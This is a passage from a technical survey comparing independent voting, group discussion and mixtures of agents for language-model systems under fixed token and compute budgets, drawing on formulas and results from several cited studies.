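The rule also uses fewer calls than taking seven votes every time, because it stops as soon as the first few copies agree. In the 1,111-agent tree, requiring a lead of four would take about 4.1 votes per agent, or 4,500 calls in all, and reduce the chance of any wrong vote to about 0.001%. However, a disputed question takes longer, because the extra copies start only after the first ones have disagreed.

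Test calls suggested that a lead of three votes would be enough for the million moves, and the system made every move correctly. Each move needed at least three votes, for a total of more than 3.1 million calls. The first three rounds of voting settled the vast majority of moves, although one move took 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, so on this task redundancy was a cheaper way to get reliability than using a more capable model. They derived the growth in cost from the formulas rather than by running the full system at several lengths. The error rates they sampled did stay roughly constant as they added disks, as the formulas assume.

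The low cost depended on voting after every small step. If one call covers many steps, two copies agree only when they match on all of them. With a 1% error rate per step, the formulas imply that the whole task would be about 2.7 times as expensive with 100 steps per call, and about 23,000 times as expensive with 1,000.

### Why the puzzle was a favourable case

Every prompt contained the full strategy for the puzzle, so no agent had to work out a plan or decide how to divide the task. A program could check whether two answers matched exactly. The agents also had little use for a large thinking budget. The system discarded any response longer than 750 tokens, because long responses usually came from a confused model and were wrong about 10% of the time. Losing thinking time to critique would probably matter more on a task where longer thinking improves the answer.

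The steps were also about equally easy, which made voting effective. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used the same voting rule, with a required lead of three votes, on a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. With 11 checkers a side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised the success rate of the model o4-mini from 14% to 76%, for about three times the tokens. With 12 a side, which takes 168 moves, voting raised it from zero to 16%. On a few moves, the model gave a wrong answer more than half the time, often because it dropped a checker when copying a long row of the same colour, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. A method that had the model work several moves ahead before voting reached 56%, but used nearly 15 times as many tokens as the version without votes.

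Errors may also spread from step to step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that on realistic long tasks, one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This is a reason to vote early, before other agents build on a mistake.

Passing work from one agent to the next was unusually safe in the Hanoi puzzle, because the position of the disks contains nearly everything the next agent needs. In most work, agents pass on a summary, which can leave things out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this loss. If each handoff lowers the log-probability of success by $h$, a chain of $L$ single-step agents succeeds with probability at most $e^{-(L-1)h}$, however good the votes are. A million-step task therefore needs both wrong votes and losses at handoffs to be about as rare as one in a million.

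Anchan and Sen also estimated the loss on a bookkeeping task, in which a model wrote a note for a fresh copy of itself after every few transactions. After adjusting for the accuracy a model loses when its history is long, they estimated that a note of about 180 tokens cut the next agent's chance of success by roughly 3.5%, though the estimate was too noisy to rule out no loss. The 1,111-agent tree has 1,110 links between agents, so keeping the total loss below 1% would require each link to fail less than about once in 100,000 times. Wentworth's badly conveyed question is a loss of this kind, and seven copies that receive the same incomplete instructions can agree on the same wrong answer.

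A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues came closer to the delegation in HCH. Agents multiplied large numbers by repeatedly splitting the problem in two, and voted on how to split it and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Agents at each split passed up only one chosen answer, as in the 7,777-call tree, so the work below did not have to run again for every copy. But the possible splits were too varied for a program to match, so separate agents had to read the candidates and vote. With seven candidates and up to seven voters, one decision can involve 49 readings. This voting adds to total compute but takes no thinking time from the agents solving the problem.

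## How much is lost when reading and thinking share one budget?

Agents that discuss a question use tokens to read one another's answers, which may leave fewer for thinking. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives a formula for the loss, which is almost zero until agents no longer have enough tokens left to finish a solution, and then becomes almost total. In experiments with five small models, independent voting did at least as well as group discussion in 93% of settings, and its advantage was largest when tokens were scarcest.

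### What each message takes from an agent

Each agent works within a window of $W$ tokens. The window has to hold the question ($q$ tokens), a small fixed overhead ($c$) and a message of about $m$ tokens from each of the other $n-1$ agents. The room left for thinking is

$$g=W-q-c-(n-1)m$$

The hour-long discussion in the earlier example follows the same rule, with each additional agent taking 15 minutes from everyone's thinking time.

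The formula counts only reading. Writing critiques and replies, which took as long as the reading in that example, would leave less of the budget for thinking. Keeping the whole transcript in view would also leave less, because the formula assumes that agents see only the latest round.

### How accuracy depends on thinking room

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a single agent was right when they cut off its answer at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It was near zero when the limit was shorter than a solution, climbed steeply around the length of a typical solution, and then levelled off. They describe the curve as

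$$a(g)=p_{\max}\,\frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the agent's accuracy with unlimited room, $g_0$ is the room at which it reaches half of that, and $\kappa$ sets how steep the climb is. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the school mathematics problems of a benchmark called GSM8K, the fitted values were 87.4%, 256 tokens and 6.9. The model's median solution was 264 tokens long, so $g_0$ is close to the length of a typical solution.

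Christiano left open how much an agent loses when its thinking time halves. On Qwen's fitted curve, going from 1,000 tokens to 500 lowers accuracy by about one point, and going from 500 to 250 lowers it by about 46 points. Reading the same critique can therefore have little effect on the accuracy of an agent with time to spare but greatly reduce that of an agent that had barely enough time to finish.

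### From one agent's accuracy to the group's vote

The right answer wins a vote if it is more popular than any single wrong answer. Let $c_w$, the error concentration, be the chance that an agent gives the most popular wrong answer when it is wrong. The edge of the right answer over that rival is then

$$\delta=a-(1-a)c_w=(1+c_w)a-c_w$$

If half of all errors fall on the same wrong answer, the correct answer has an edge only when agents are right more than a third of the time. Below that, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Errors do cluster in practice. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, evenly spread errors would give a concentration of 1/9, but Nguyen and colleagues measured values from 0.42 to 0.67.

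Votes also count for less when agents make the same mistakes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors, $n$ agents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

independent votes. As the group grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. The measured correlations ran from 0.34 to 0.80, depending mostly on the model and the task, and barely changed with the size of the group or the window. Even at the lowest correlation, no number of agents would be worth more than about three independent votes. At the highest, the limit is 1.25. The seven copies of each agent in the 1,111-agent tree had independent errors by assumption. With a correlation of 0.34, they would count as 2.3.

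The edge and the effective number of votes combine into a single index,

$$S=\delta\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

If each vote scores 1 when it is right, −1 when it goes to the strongest wrong answer and 0 otherwise, the average score has mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one vote. $S/\sigma$ is therefore the number of standard deviations between $\delta$ and a tie. Assuming $\sigma$ is the same for every group size, the size with the highest $S$ should have the best chance of choosing correctly. When Nguyen and colleagues let $\sigma$ vary, their predicted best size changed in only 7 of 140 cases, each time by one agent.

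### An invented example

The table assumes a window of 2,000 tokens, of which the question takes 150, overhead takes 50 and each message takes 250. An agent is right 90% of the time with unlimited room to think, and half as often with 250 tokens. The curve's steepness is 4, the error concentration is 0.5 and the error correlation is 0.3. The last column gives the index for the same number of agents voting without reading one another's answers, which leaves each agent 1,800 tokens to think.

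| Agents | Tokens left to think | Accuracy of each agent | Edge $\delta$ | Effective votes | $S$ with reading | $S$ without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 90.0% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1,550 | 89.9% | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 89.9% | 0.85 | 1.88 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 89.7% | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 800 | 89.1% | 0.84 | 2.27 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
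| 6 | 550 | 86.3% | 0.79 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 7 | 300 | 60.7% | 0.41 | 2.50 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.1% | −0.50 | 2.58 | −0.80 | 1.36 |

With up to five agents, reading does little harm because every agent can still finish its solution. Going from six agents to seven leaves each with 250 fewer tokens, and accuracy falls from 86% to 61%. With eight, each agent has only 50 tokens and almost never reaches the right answer, and the group would do worse than any one of its members working alone.

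With a larger window, the group can include more agents before the collapse. With 1,000 tokens, the best group has two agents and an index of 0.99. With 3,000 tokens, it has nine agents and an index of 1.36. Each extra thousand tokens raises the index less than the one before, and because of the shared errors, no window could raise it above about 1.55.

The index is better at ranking group sizes than at predicting accuracy. It relies on a normal approximation, which is crude when there are only a few votes. For the single agent in the table, the approximation gives an accuracy of 96%, but the agent's accuracy was set at 90%.

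### What happened in 980 settings

Nguyen and colleagues ran five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, MMLU-Pro and a test of common sense. They tested every combination of model and benchmark with seven windows, from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight agents, for a total of 980 settings. In each discussion, the agents answered, read one another's answers, answered again and voted. For comparison, the same number of agents with the same window voted after reading only the question.

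Independent voting matched or beat discussion in 93% of the settings, though many of the differences were small. When each setting was tested statistically, voting was significantly better in 57% and discussion in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the remaining 42.5%. The comparison fixed the window and the number of agents rather than total compute, and discussion had the advantage of a second round of answers.

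Averaged over all the settings, discussion was right 55.0% of the time, independent voting 69.3%, and a single agent 64.5%. When the researchers counted only the group size that suited discussion best in each window, discussion was right 67.8% of the time and voting 69.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from groups that were too large for their window, as in the last rows of the invented table.

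In the tightest window, 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 percentage points. That figure exaggerates the effect, because in groups of five or more the messages alone would have used up all 1,200 tokens. The experimenters gave agents in those groups a minimum of 64 tokens, too few for most to solve anything. Without the settings that hit this minimum, the lead was 13.7 points. They tested much larger windows, of 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, only with Qwen on school mathematics. With each method at its best group size, the two differed by less than a point, which was within the noise.

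Two checks suggest that the collapse came from a lack of thinking room rather than from long inputs, which can confuse language models even when they have plenty of room to answer. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the minimum allowance in the worst setting, accuracy recovered as the allowance passed the length of a typical solution. Moving the question from before the other agents' messages to after them changed accuracy by less than a point on average.

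The theory also predicts the best group size in advance, using measurements of single agents and their first answers but no data from discussions. On average, the predicted sizes came within 1.4 points of the best available, while always using eight agents fell 26.8 points short and always using one fell 4.1 short. The theory correctly predicted whether a group would beat a single agent in 81% of settings. Its worst failure was Gemma-3-12B on the common-sense test, where it predicted that groups of every size would beat a single agent, but none did. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an ability curve fitted too closely to only seven measurements.

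Rereading one's own work can cause a similar loss. In a separate test, the same models revised their own drafts without other agents. In the smallest window, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy by between 1 and 44 points. With the best window size and number of rounds, revision raised accuracy by at most 6.7 points over the first draft, and often not at all.

All of these models are small, and a typical solution took them between about 140 and 480 tokens. Models that reason for thousands of tokens would run out of room at much larger windows. The formula does not depend on scale, so multiplying every token count in the invented example by 100 leaves the index unchanged. Models can therefore run out of room even in a window of 200,000 tokens if solutions and messages each take 25,000. Nobody has yet checked whether the measured curve keeps its shape at that length. The experiment also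 had no judge, so its results apply to group discussion and not to judged debate.

### When reading other agents' answers would pay

The index leaves out anything the agents learn from one another, because it uses their accuracy before they revise. Nguyen and colleagues treat learning as a possible rise in $p_{\max}$, the accuracy an agent reaches with unlimited room. Write $\phi(g)$ for the fraction of that accuracy it achieves with $g$ tokens, and $g_{\text{alone}}$ for the room it would have if it read only the question. If reading raises the ceiling by $\Delta p$, discussion can beat independent voting by the same number of agents only when

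$$\Delta p\,\phi(g)>p_{\max}\bigl(\phi(g_{\text{alone}})-\phi(g)\bigr)$$

The left side is the accuracy gained from what the messages contain, and the right side is the accuracy lost by making room for them. In the invented example, the messages would need to raise the agents' ceiling by about 0.8 percentage points with five agents, 3.8 with six, and 43 with seven. An increase of 43 points is impossible because the ceiling is already 90%.

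Nguyen and colleagues directly measured the gain from reading in two models, giving each agent 2,048 tokens for thinking whether or not it read another agent's answer. After reading, Falcon3-7B improved by 2.3 points on school mathematics and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B got worse by 2.0 and 3.8 points. In a group of five with the invented window, Falcon's gains would be large enough to make up for the thinking tokens lost to reading. Qwen's agents would have done better without reading, even though it took no tokens from their thinking in this test.

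There is therefore a little evidence of a benefit. It comes from agents that read one answer by a copy of themselves, which is a weak test of critique. A copy that made a different mistake, or one that had found a specific flaw, might help more. The condition also treats the correlation between errors as fixed, but agents that have read the same messages may converge on the same answer, and each vote would then add less than the formula implies.

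### Messages that take nothing from thinking

If reading a message takes up none of the reader's thinking room, $m$ is zero in the formula. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as discussion in which each agent has its own window, so reading does not use up the allowance for reasoning. Each agent then has the same room to think however many others there are, and the collapse does not occur. Under the theory, the largest available group is then best, though shared errors still limit its gains.

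In the invented example, if reading messages didn't use up the thinking budget, eight agents would each keep 1,800 tokens, and their index would be 1.36 instead of −0.80. Eight agents who never read one another have the same index, so any help from the messages would be a net gain. The messages would still add to total compute, since it takes 8 × 7 × 250 = 14,000 tokens for all eight agents to read one another's answers.

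Shortening the messages has nearly the same effect. If the eight agents exchanged summaries of 50 tokens instead of 250, each would have 1,450 tokens left, and the index would again be about 1.36. Short summaries avoid almost all of the loss under this formula because it has no term for the information they omit.

### When total compute is the limit

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) include that loss of information in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. They fix total compute and ask whether to use it for one agent that thinks for longer or for many agents that answer the same yes-or-no question. In their simplest arrangement, one central agent reads the answers. With a 2,000-token context window and 250-token messages, it can read at most eight, so any compute used for additional agents is wasted.

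The agents can get around this limit by voting in small groups, which pass their verdicts up a tree to further votes. A majority vote strengthens a slight lead over chance. Lossy messages weaken it again, and errors that the whole group shares survive the vote. In groups of $b$ agents, one level of the tree multiplies a slight lead by

$$\alpha=\gamma\bigl(\rho+(1-\rho)f_b\bigr)$$

Here $f_b$ is the boost from a majority vote when errors are independent, which is 1.875 for groups of five. As before, $\rho$ is the correlation between errors, and $\gamma$ measures how accurately the reader understands verdicts. It equals 1 when the reader understands every verdict correctly and falls by 0.02 for each percentage point of verdicts misread.

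Liu and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is 1 or less, adding levels eventually leaves the tree no better than a coin toss. Their formula gives rough estimates of when this could happen with the correlations in the 980-setting experiment. A tree of five-agent groups would fail once readers misunderstand about 18% of verdicts at the lowest correlation, 0.34, or about 7% at the highest, 0.80.

A tree that avoids this problem may still be a poor use of compute. Liu and colleagues show that quadrupling the number of agents can at most double a slight lead over chance, even with perfect messages and independent errors. A tree therefore can't improve faster than a single agent on tasks where giving that agent four times the compute to think longer at least doubles its lead.

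In this theory, reading uses up total compute and fills the central agent's context window, but never shortens the thinking of the agents who answer. The collapse it predicts therefore comes from shared errors and lost information. It also assumes that accuracy rises smoothly from the first token of thinking, with no minimum length for a solution. When Nguyen and colleagues fitted such a curve to their single-agent measurements, it had a typical error of 11.7 percentage points on lengths left out of the fit, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues tested their own predictions only in simulations that follow the theory's assumptions. They suggest that critique and debate could help by making messages more reliable or errors less alike, but did not measure either effect.

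### Coordination overhead in working teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that take many steps and require tools, including financial analysis, software repair and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, all with a matched reasoning budget that averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

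The overhead in the table is the increase in turns over a single agent, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. The tokens per turn are the average each turn would get if 4,800 tokens had to cover all of them.

| Arrangement | Average turns | Overhead | Tokens per turn | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 667 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 11.4 | 58% | 421 | 37.0% |
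| Group discussion | 26.1 | 263% | 184 | 47.7% |
| Central coordinator | 27.7 | 285% | 173 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator and discussion | 44.3 | 515% | 108 | 45.2% |

The real shortage may have been milder, because it is unclear whether all the messages counted towards the limit. Kim and colleagues state that they matched reasoning tokens, but they also describe the overheads as token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times that of a single agent. In the second row, a program joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a majority, so this is not an example of independent voting.

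Turns increased faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

which gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They concluded that under a fixed budget each agent's reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. Their own tests with larger teams don't fully support a limit that low, since the weaker of two Gemini models did best with seven.

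Whether a team was worth its overhead depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator solved 81% more tasks than a single agent, because one agent could study company filings while another read the news. In Minecraft, every kind of team solved 39% to 70% fewer tasks than a single agent. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and teams used their tokens to divide up work that one agent could have finished in three turns.

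In the theory of Nguyen and colleagues, every agent works on the whole question, so the theory does not cover cases like the financial one. When agents divide a task, each has less to do, which can offset the tokens used for reading. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found this pattern in teams of agents that build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and rose after that, while the total increased throughout. The team that used the fewest tokens per agent did not necessarily build the best application, because token counts do not measure quality.

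Overhead alone does not explain the failures in Minecraft, because the separate agents had the lowest overhead of any team and still did worst there. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results, overhead did not reliably predict success, even when combined with the number of tools a task required. Their best-supported finding was that teams add little when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks.

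## At equal compute, does discussion beat independent answers and a vote?

In most tests, discussion does not beat a vote among independent answers. In the largest comparison, on 23 open models, three agents that discussed a question for three rounds did about as well as a vote among nine independent answers, but processed more than three times as many tokens. Discussion did better in a few other experiments, on a larger model and on requests for harmful content, but either the lead was small or the groups had help that the control lacked.

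### What a fair comparison holds equal

Group discussion became popular after Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that it made language models more accurate than a single model answering alone. Their three agents each answered twice, for a total of six calls, so the gain could have come from the discussion or from having more attempts to choose from. A fair control also uses six calls, but for independent answers followed by a vote. When Huang and colleagues ran this control on school mathematics, discussion no longer had an advantage, according to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026).

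Using the same number of model calls does not guarantee equal compute, because agents in a discussion have more to read. Suppose a question is 200 tokens long and each answer is 400. Three agents discuss the question for three rounds, and in the second and third rounds each agent reads the other two agents' latest answers.

| | Discussion | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 |
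| Tokens written | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Tokens read | 6,600 | 1,800 |
| All tokens | 10,200 | 5,400 |

An experimenter who matches calls or written tokens should compare this discussion with nine independent answers. One who matches all tokens should allow 17.

Measuring machine time gives a figure in between. A language model reads a text all at once but writes one token at a time, and the processors must reload the model's weights from memory for each token it writes. On the hardware that Wunderlich and colleagues assumed, their formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. At that rate, the discussion uses as much machine time as ten independent answers. How many answers the same money would buy depends on how much more a provider charges for writing than for reading. The vote finishes sooner in any case, because the independent answers can all run at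 once, while each round of a discussion has to wait for the one before.

### Nine calls, with and without discussion

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model discussed 100 questions per task over three rounds and then voted. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

| Task | One agent | Discussion | Nine answers and a vote |
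|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion looks useful compared with a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where most models already scored close to 100%. The advantage disappears when discussion is compared with a vote over nine independent answers. The only statistically significant difference between those two methods was on common sense, where the vote led by 2.3 points. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but discussion processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

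Most of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test, Ferreira and colleagues let ten teams of mixed models discuss for up to five rounds. Average accuracy was 84.6% when the agents voted straight away and 87.2% after they had read one another's answers once. It stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% in later rounds. Each round added three more calls, so the extra attempts may account for part of even the first gain.

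Two technical faults distorted the results in opposite directions until the researchers corrected them. In one fault, five models that reason at length filled their context windows with the transcript of the discussion and had no room left for a final answer. The scoring program counted the missing answers as errors. This alone put discussion 1.8 points behind the vote. With larger windows, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points.

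The other fault affected GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where discussion at first led by 3.2 points. Eight models had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which cut off many of the independent attempts. The limit affected discussions less, because agents could start from a peer's answer and finish sooner. When every model could use its full 40,960 tokens, the vote led by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Discussions typically produced only 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine independent attempts, so on these questions matching written tokens would have favored discussion more than matching calls did.

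### Agents that revise alone

When agents answer independently and vote, they don't revise their answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether revision helps more when agents see each other's answers or only their own. Ten copies of a model answered a question, revised twice and voted. Before revising, each copy read the other nine's answers in one condition and only its own in the other. Both conditions used the same number of calls, but discussion used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

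The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two hard tests, GSM-Hard (school mathematics with unusually large numbers) and MMLU-Hard (university-level subjects). Revising alone scored higher in all six combinations of model and test, by 1.7 to 6.0 points in five of them and by 27.6 in the sixth. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was not statistically significant on either test.

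Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard was the outlier, scoring 20.7% with discussion and 48.3% when revising alone. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. In 56% of the problems that the model solved by revising alone but not through discussion, a majority of agents had the right answer before the discussion began, so a vote at that point would have been correct.

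Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave agents reasoning about unrelated problems in place of their peers' answers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% with the irrelevant text and 58.8% with the peers' answers. The irrelevant text was still competent arithmetic, which may have helped, but this result gives little reason to think the content of the peers' answers was valuable.

Some of the harm came from tight token limits. When each answer was limited to 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's final answers on MMLU-Hard were cut off before stating a choice, and discussion trailed by 26.3 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3.3 points. Qwen's result on the same test was sensitive to sampling temperature. At a higher temperature, which makes answers more varied, the score for revising alone dropped from 66.7% to 60.0%. Discussion scored 61.7%, and the difference between the two was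 well within the noise.

A single agent with a higher token limit can sometimes do better than a group. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent with ten times the usual limit and instructions to check its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while ten discussing agents scored 60.7% using 17,401. On GSM-Hard, however, the single agent scored 43.5% and the group 58.8%. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with the same budget of thinking tokens, single agents outperform groups on questions that require linking several facts.

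### Discussing only when the answers differ

An average can hide questions where discussion helps a great deal. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for such questions using two models of about 8 billion parameters. They compared three methods, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question: a single answer, three answers and a vote, and a debate in which two agents argued for three rounds before a further call to the same model gave a verdict.

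Discussion was the best method in one of four combinations of model and test. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts, Llama scored 43.7% with discussion and 40.3% with a vote. On school mathematics, it scored 60.7% with discussion and 83.3% with a vote. In the mathematics test, the discussing agents had only 64 to 192 tokens per turn, while the voting agents had 320. Small models often need more than 192 tokens to solve such problems, so the short turns probably explain much of the gap.

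Despite the equal limit, the two methods used different amounts of compute. On MuSiQue, Llama wrote a median of 26 tokens in total for three votes and 518 for a discussion, about 20 times as many. The ratio falls to 2.4 when all tokens are counted, because every call reread about 2,000 tokens of background text. Discussion also cost 2.4 times as much money, since the provider charged the same for reading as for writing. Llama's gain of 3.4 points on MuSiQue therefore does not show that discussion is better at equal compute.

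Hu and colleagues then sorted Llama's 300 MuSiQue questions by how far the three independent answers agreed.

| Independent answers | Questions | Wrong votes that discussion corrected | Right votes that discussion spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agreed | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All three differed | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, discussion did very little damage, mainly because the vote was seldom right. But 31 of the 47 useful discussions were on questions where at least two answers agreed, including 17 where the vote had been unanimous and wrong. A program that checks only for disagreement would miss those 17, which are the most interesting cases for discussion because a few more votes would probably have repeated the mistake.

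Discussing a question only when all three answers differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. For Llama, this rule used about half as much compute as discussing every question.

### Where discussion came out ahead

Wunderlich and colleagues matched methods on estimated machine time, allowing up to about 20 times what one answer takes. They tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Besides voting and discussion, they tried a mixture of agents, in which one layer of agents answers, the next layer reads those answers and writes new ones, and a final agent writes a single answer. In the main test, every agent was a copy of the same model.

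| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Independent voting | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Discussion | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Twenty independent answers did no better than ten, as expected from the limit on effective votes when copies of a model share their errors. This is the best argument for discussion at high compute budgets, because once more votes add almost nothing, even an inefficient exchange of reasoning might be a better use of the same compute. Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting when the budget is below about three times the compute needed for one answer.

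Discussion's 1.3-point lead is weak evidence, however, because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. A paired comparison would be more precise, since all the methods answered the same questions, but the margins don't account for this. Each score is also the best of several configurations, and discussion and the mixture had more chances of a lucky high score because they had two settings to vary, while voting had only one. The mixture's 2.7-point lead is more convincing, since it was also among the most efficient methods on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

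In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) measured safety instead of accuracy. They gave groups of three different models requests for harmful content from the HarmBench benchmark and counted unsafe responses over three rounds. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for two of these groups.

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Each model revises alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
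| Plain discussion | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Discussion with an added questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |

With the same number of model calls, plain discussion was safer than revising alone by 4.1 and 2.3 points. Adding GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model that questioned the agents' reasoning, improved safety more. Asad and colleagues then tested whether more compute could replace the discussion. They sampled five independent responses per model, which used more tokens than the discussion with a questioner. On average, 42.7% of these responses were unsafe. A system that could always pick a safe response when at least one of the five was safe would lower this to 29.7%, almost the same as the discussion's 28.9%.

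They also let self-critique continue until it used about as many tokens as a three-round discussion, and report that it still produced more unsafe responses. One model needed up to nine revisions to come close. This is the strongest claim for discussion at equal compute, but the totals in the table complicate it. On HarmBench, self-critique with written rules was much safer than discussion, even when the discussion included the questioner. Discussion was safer than self-critique in seven of eight versions once the agents had a memory of lessons from earlier failures, which the self-critics lacked. On a second benchmark, where the harmful request emerges over a conversation, discussion with a questioner was safer even without the memory, with 4.5% unsafe responses against 8.1% in the first group.

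### Why the vote does most of the work

In 2025, Choi, Zhu and Li gave a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, restate the argument and extend it. It treats an agent's belief as a stock of $S$ imaginary votes spread over the possible answers. A share $p$ of them is for the right answer, and the agent gives that answer with probability $p$. The agent then reads the answers of $n$ peers and adds $w$ votes for each answer it reads. If the peers are on average also right with probability $p$, its expected new belief in the right answer is

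$$E[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{pS+wnp}{S+wn}=p$$

A quantity like this is called a martingale, which means its expected next value is its current value. Suppose an agent has ten imaginary votes, six of them for the right answer, and reads the answers of four peers who are each right 60% of the time. On average, the peers add 2.4 votes for the right answer and 1.6 for others, so the right answer has 8.4 votes out of 14, which is still 60%. The agent's belief may rise to 71% or fall to 43% in any one discussion, but the average over many discussions stays at 60%.

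If five agents who are each right 60% of the time answer independently, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, each agent is still right 60% of the time, and so is the group. In this model, discussion cannot raise an agent's average accuracy, and it can remove the independence that makes a vote more accurate than a single agent.

The argument depends on agents treating a peer's answer as one more vote, whatever reasoning comes with it. An agent that can tell a sound argument from a flawed one breaks that assumption. Liu and colleagues represent this private critique as $m$ further votes. Let $\delta$ be the expected number of these that go to the right answer, beyond the $mp$ that would go there if the agent merely repeated its existing belief. Then

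$$E[p_{\text{new}}]=p+\frac{\delta}{S+m+wn}$$

In the example, suppose critique adds two votes, and 1.6 of them go to the right answer instead of the 1.2 expected from the agent's existing belief. The agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 62.5%. Critique of the same quality in the next round adds only about 1.8 percentage points, because the number of votes has grown from 10 to 16. This fits the finding that most of the benefit comes from the first exchange. If critique is worse than the agent's existing belief, $\delta$ is negative and discussion does harm.

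Real agents do not follow the martingale exactly. In the transcripts that Ferreira and colleagues studied, agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Useful critique could explain the difference, but so could agents simply adopting the most popular answer when most of the group is right. Switching to the popular answer adds nothing that the final vote would not have supplied.

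Liu and colleagues tried to raise $\delta$ by training. They gave a model pairs of its own conflicting solutions and rewarded it for reaching the right answer after reading both. One round of discussion among five copies of the trained 8-billion-parameter model then raised average accuracy on competition mathematics from 56.7% to 61.6%. With ordinary training, discussion lowered it from 54.2% to 53.6%. Training can therefore improve critique, but the comparison is not at equal compute, because the discussion took ten calls and the first vote took five. Voting on up to 32 independent answers from the specially trained model reached 65.0%, but this took more calls than the discussion, so the study doesn't show which method is more accurate at ten calls.

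### Do windows, mixed models or the task explain the difference?

Small context windows explain many of the worst results for discussion, including most of those in the 980-setting experiment. When Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the windows, and when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit on answers, discussion closed most of the gap with voting but did not overtake it. Context space may also matter for the mixture of agents. Its agents read only the previous layer's answers, while the discussing agents also kept earlier rounds in context. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the mixture kept improving as it grew.

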